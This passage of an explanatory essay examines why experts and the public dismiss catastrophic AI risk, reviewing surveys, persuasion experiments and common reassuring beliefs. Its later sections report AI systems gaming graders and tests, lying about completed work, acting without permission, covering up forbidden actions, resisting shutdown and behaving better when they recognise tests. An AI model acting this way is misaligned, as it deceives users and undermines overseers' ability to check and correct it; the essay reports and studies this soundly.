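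- 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI
- 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about
- 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own
- 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly
- 17% that safety work often slows progress and wastes time

Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 77% and the 43% who thought people overstate the risks add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views, so people can evidently think a danger is exaggerated without dismissing it.

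The experts who thought that people overstate the risks also tended to see AI as a tool and to trust that people could switch it off. Others tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Neither view is about whether a machine with goals would choose kind ones.

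None of the nine statements covered the folk belief, so the survey can't show how many experts hold it. The way Field chose the statements does give a little evidence. In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews and turned the top nine into the survey's statements. If many interviewees had replied that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to harm people, that objection would probably have made the list. If fewer had said so, it could easily have been left out, or the language model could have grouped it with another objection.

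Field also asked experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, and published a selection of the answers. One expert wrote that today's language models have broad understanding but "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This expert separated intelligence from motive, as the orthogonality thesis does, and found this reassuring, since a system with no goals has no bad goals. Another thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not evil AI. No expert in the selection expected an advanced AI to be good.

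Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. About 63% of participants knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks (a correlation of -0.23) and less likely to trust the off switch (-0.30). But the causation may run the other way, since people who already take the danger seriously have more reason to read about it. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else. Their presence could produce much of a correlation this size.

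A team at University College London ran a much larger survey, asking over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Among the 3,718 replies the team sorted, malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control accounted for 4%, and existential risk for 3.4%.

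Karanam presents the result as a correction to headlines about extinction. Few researchers named extinction as their biggest worry, but that is weak evidence of how many reject the risk. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, might well name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is happening now. Only 1.4% of the replies expressed no concern about AI. The researchers' answers resemble the most common reason in the Rethink Priorities study, that something else matters more.

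### How far arguments change people's minds

Experiments suggest that hearing the case for the risk changes people's estimates of it slightly, and mostly among those new to the subject. Unfamiliarity with the case is therefore probably not the only reason people dismiss the risk.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power, read one short argument, then estimated again. Their first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. As in the national polls, the typical participant saw the risk as high enough to be concerned about but far from likely. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by 1.3 percentage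 points.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, though it did poorly at raising their estimates. So when people call an argument for AI risk compelling, they may be reacting to little more than its tone, or being polite.

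People's estimates also depended heavily on the format, so their opinions were not settled. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, two of which were for chances below 5%, than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

The arguments that raised participants' estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or technology moving too fast. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents did less well, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested this was because the argument mentioned that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction, and 5% was lower than most participants' existing estimates.

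A live event had a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then presented counterarguments. Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the risk before and after the event, and matched both answers for 89 people. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose by about 6 percentage points. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

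These people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and half of them already put the risk at about 50% or higher. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. The speaker also helped to run the study. Still, the newcomers' response fits Field's idea that some scepticism comes from never having encountered the arguments. Field's experiment gives this idea less support. Experts read either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a short news article that didn't mention existential risk, and none of these clearly changed their opinions.

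In three experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) had some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. These participants rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read no headlines did, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All groups thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs were more likely than catastrophe.

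In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI people say would move them to act. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which in each set would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best and messages about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last of the six themes. The researchers offer psychological explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but the message test didn't check any of these. It also can't show that people disbelieved the messages about extinction, because it only ranks messages against each other. A parent may fully accept that AI could end humanity and still be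 quicker to sign a petition about chatbots and children.

### Reasons that people leave out

People's own explanations are an imperfect guide to why they dismiss the risk. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may have been unaware of their real reasons and made up plausible ones afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did. Some people may also have several reasons, any one of which would be enough. If they also think that powerful AI is centuries away, for example, convincing them that humans could lose control of it would leave them just as unworried.

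The folk belief is particularly easy to miss because people seldom write down what they take for granted. Suppose a man assumes, without having thought about it, that a brilliant machine would not want to hurt anyone. He then finds the idea of extinction from AI silly and writes that it won't happen. Rethink Priorities coded only what people wrote, so his answer would count only as disbelief in extinction. If a quarter of the people counted that way had reasoned like him, they would make up about 6% of those who disagreed, slightly more than the share who said AI was incapable of doing harm.

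People also agree with many more reasons than they volunteer. In the Rethink Priorities study, less than 3% of the whole sample, including people who agreed with the statement, mentioned human control. In Field's survey, 35% of experts agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. The two groups are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference between experts and the public probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The same may be true of kindness. Hardly anyone volunteers it as a reason, but when Myers and Everett asked directly, people on average expected greater intelligence to make a machine care more.

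### Whether belief in kind machines makes people dismiss the risk

The belief that greater intelligence brings kindness has clearly led a few people to reject the worry about misaligned AI. It was the reason the young Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence, and it is much of the reason Mo Gawdat wants to hand power to AI. Both had thought about the subject far more than most people, so their cases show only that the belief can have this effect.

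To find out how common the effect is, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they think intelligence makes a machine kinder and whether they dismiss the risk of misaligned AI. None of the polls or surveys of reasons described here asked both questions. Myers and Everett came closest in their Study 3, which found a weak link between expecting better motives and expecting less danger. However, participants rated the danger of the imaginary OmegaAI, which is different from giving an opinion on whether real companies could lose control of real machines.

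Even if people who expect smarter AI to be kinder do worry less about misalignment, the lack of worry might come first. Someone who finds AI useful and pleasant to talk to may already be unworried and then, when a researcher asks, suppose that a smarter version would be even nicer. General optimism about technology could also produce both opinions.

The indirect evidence suggests that the belief that greater intelligence brings kindness explains only a small part of why people dismiss the worry about misaligned AI. Hardly anyone gives it as a reason, and the public seems to have a low opinion of the morals of existing AI. Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three quarters of the 1,604 adults in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. Those respondents could still expect a future superintelligence to be more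 ethical, but they would have to expect it to differ greatly from existing AI.

Political trends suggest causes other than the folk belief. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. The folk belief could explain this change only if it had faded among liberals but not among conservatives, and there is no obvious reason why it would. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation, since President Trump has played down the danger. The belief could still make some people in both groups less worried.

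To illustrate how much the belief might matter, suppose half of all Americans think greater intelligence makes a machine kinder, and 30% of them dismiss the risk, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 25% would then dismiss it, the same share as were not concerned in Quinnipiac's poll. If the belief caused the whole difference, talking everyone out of it would reduce that share by only a fifth, from 25% to 20%.

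A survey of about 600 people would have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. Showing that the belief causes the dismissal would take an experiment. Researchers could give half the participants a short explanation of why a very intelligent machine might not care about people, and give the other half an equally serious passage on another subject, since the argument about music shows that almost any text can seem persuasive. They would then ask all the participants what motives they expect a very intelligent machine to have and how likely they think a disaster is. If the explanation changed the motives people expected but not how likely they thought a disaster was, the folk belief would be a mistake about machines that has little effect on how much people fear them.

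## Whether the other reassuring beliefs hold up

Hardly anyone who dismisses the danger says that a clever machine would be kind. People are more likely to say that powerful AI is too far away, or that humans will stay in control of it. Each of these beliefs could be true even if intelligence brings no kindness, so each needs checking separately. Some are true of systems already in use.

### "It is too far off"

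The best case for this belief is that work done today may be wasted, because nobody knows what a dangerous AI system would look like decades from now. Past alarms were also premature. One American who answered a Rethink Priorities survey in 2023 recalled writing a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984, and nothing terrible had happened in the 39 years since.

Arguing from the weakness of current AI is harder now than in 2023, when another respondent complained about Siri's dictation. In September 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model the highest rating on its own scale of cybersecurity ability, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

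In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

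Their main evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to a Chinese-language article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR used an index that combines many test results. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on it, and from October 2025 they gained about 29, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so with AI's help alone, progress would run at

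1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old rate. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

This evidence is shaky. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would almost vanish. METR described the 80% as a guess, and its public report leaves out the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up.

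The group's forecasts also changed during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the dates barely changed in August, and the sharp revision followed in November.

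Other experts have expected a much longer wait. In an AI Impacts survey that Field cites, the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. In Field's own survey, only 27% agreed that existing methods of machine learning can produce AI that outdoes the best human scientists. Both surveys predate the speed-up that METR measured, and Field warns that such results go out of date within a few years. But if existing methods can't produce such AI, rising test scores could level off before AI reaches that point.

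It is therefore still uncertain whether such AI is far off, but the conclusion that nobody needs to worry yet is harder to defend. Even if the November forecast overstates the chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 by a factor of five, that chance would still be 7% to 13%. And if making such a system safe takes ten years of research, a system that arrives in 2036 is not far off.

### "It only does what people program it to do"

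This is true of much ordinary software. A payroll program adds overtime because a programmer wrote an instruction to add it, and if the totals are wrong, someone can look for the faulty line. Even such a program may not do what the programmer intended, because it follows the instructions as written.

The belief that a computer does only what it was programmed to do is false of language models, except in a narrow sense. A language model runs on code that people wrote, and the computer follows that code exactly. But most of the code describes calculations with billions of parameters, and the model's behaviour depends on the values of those parameters, which no programmer chooses.

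Training sets a model's parameters. First the model predicts the next word in a huge amount of text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right words more likely. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, scores the attempts. The procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the grader, but they can't choose exactly what the model learns, because a model can learn different things and still earn the same score.

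*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

Their own experiment tested whether a language model had learned to do what its users and developers want or what its grader rewards. These usually coincide, so the researchers created a conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward one style of computer code while users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

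grader gap = share of the first copy's code in the first style − share of the second copy's code in that style

Suppose the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 points, so the model tends to follow the grader. A negative gap would mean it tends to follow the users or leaders.

The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When they set other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

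The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finished work. That belief made little difference for the early version.

The researchers checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

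The o3 versions were not finished products, so the experiment can't show how often a released model puts its grader first. But score-chasing also happens outside experiments. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely do things nobody intended to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. Their developers wanted working programs and did not tell the systems to fake them.

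### "Without feelings it has no motive"

The best argument for this belief comes from Hume's view that reason only serves the passions. If he is right, a machine with reason but no passions would do nothing.

But a machine can have something that directs its actions as a passion would, without being a feeling. A chess computer predicts where each move could lead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. It will sacrifice its queen to win, though it takes no pleasure in winning. A system that ranked actions by how much money they brought in could pursue money in the same way, and would defraud widowers if fraud ranked highest.

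Language models can behave like this without an explicit scoring rule. Højmark and colleagues describe asking a model in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It acted against the user's request to get a better score, and this explanation doesn't assume that it enjoyed the score.

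Even a machine without feelings has a reason to resist being turned off, because once it is off it can't achieve its goal, whether that is making money or making paperclips. This is an example of instrumental convergence. In Field's survey, 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

The belief is more plausible for spite and ambition. A spiteful person wants someone else to suffer, and an ambitious person craves rank. If those motives depend on feelings, a machine without feelings would not bear a grudge against its makers or enjoy ruling them. This supports LeCun and Zador's doubt that machines would share the human drive to dominate.

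This is only partly reassuring. A machine without feelings would also lack the pity and guilt that restrain people from harming those in their way. A language model can also learn to imitate spite from human writing. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o wrote that AI should enslave humanity. It may have felt nothing, but a model that acted on such words could do as much harm as one that felt malice.

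So a system does not need feelings to pursue a goal. Some AI systems, such as a program that sorts photographs, have no goal in any useful sense, but that is because of how they work, and it could be changed without giving them feelings.

### "We can switch it off"

This is true of most AI systems in use today. A company's chatbot runs on computers that the company controls or rents, so the company can withdraw it whenever it likes.

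Even now, developers can't always switch off an AI they have built. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer can't shut down every copy. Theft could have the same result. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

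Where an off switch exists, using it may do serious harm. A group of hospitals might let an AI system order drugs, plan operations and assign nurses. After five years, few of the staff might remember how to do this themselves. If the system then began to make odd decisions, turning it off could kill patients that same week, while the danger of leaving it on would be uncertain. The managers would have a good reason to delay the shutdown, and that reason would still apply a week later.

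People also have to notice the fault in time. A weekly review is no use against an agent that can delete a company's records and their backups in a minute. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts can catch problems earlier, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's methods for examining what happens inside a model, adds that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In some laboratory tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

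No one yet knows whether people could switch off a system far more capable than today's. That depends partly on decisions that have little to do with AI research, such as whether hospitals keep enough staff who can manage without the system.

### "Developers will test it and fix it"

Developers have commercial as well as moral reasons to do this, and training has improved models' conduct a great deal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub called most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want, evhub would probably choose Claude's wishes, though it would be close.

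OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that testing can work. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at doing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also more often pressed on with tasks without asking permission, she said, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

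Both faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot that only answers questions. A user who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder may not check every file afterwards, so they rely on the agent to stay within the request and report truthfully what it deleted.

Tests revealed these faults before the public could use the model, but OpenAI had not fixed them. It cancelled the release and turned to making future models safer, and IANS found no new release date for this one. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Cancelling a release doesn't protect a company from its own model, because staff may use it for months beforehand. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a web page on its safety research, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude models took during internal use as well as in tests.

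A test catches a fault only if the model shows it during the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic found the problem, but the first result alone would have made the model look safe.

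Fixing a fault is harder still, because good behaviour has to carry over from training to situations the model meets later. A model that is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty behaves just like an honest model in training, if the grader is competent. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing such a model's lies may leave its motives unchanged and only teach it more about what graders reward. It could start lying when it no longer expects anyone to check.

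Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over, as when Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude models to give good ethical advice. But when they trained models on dilemmas like those in a test, only the scores on that test improved, so a developer can fix what a test measures without fixing the wider fault.

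Developers do find and correct many faults in present systems, so the belief is partly true. It is uncertain whether they can do the same for much more capable systems, and some of the people closest to the work are pessimistic. evhub praises current models but remains very worried about future ones. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They are especially worried that a company would use a misaligned one to build its successors, because its faults could affect those systems before anyone noticed.
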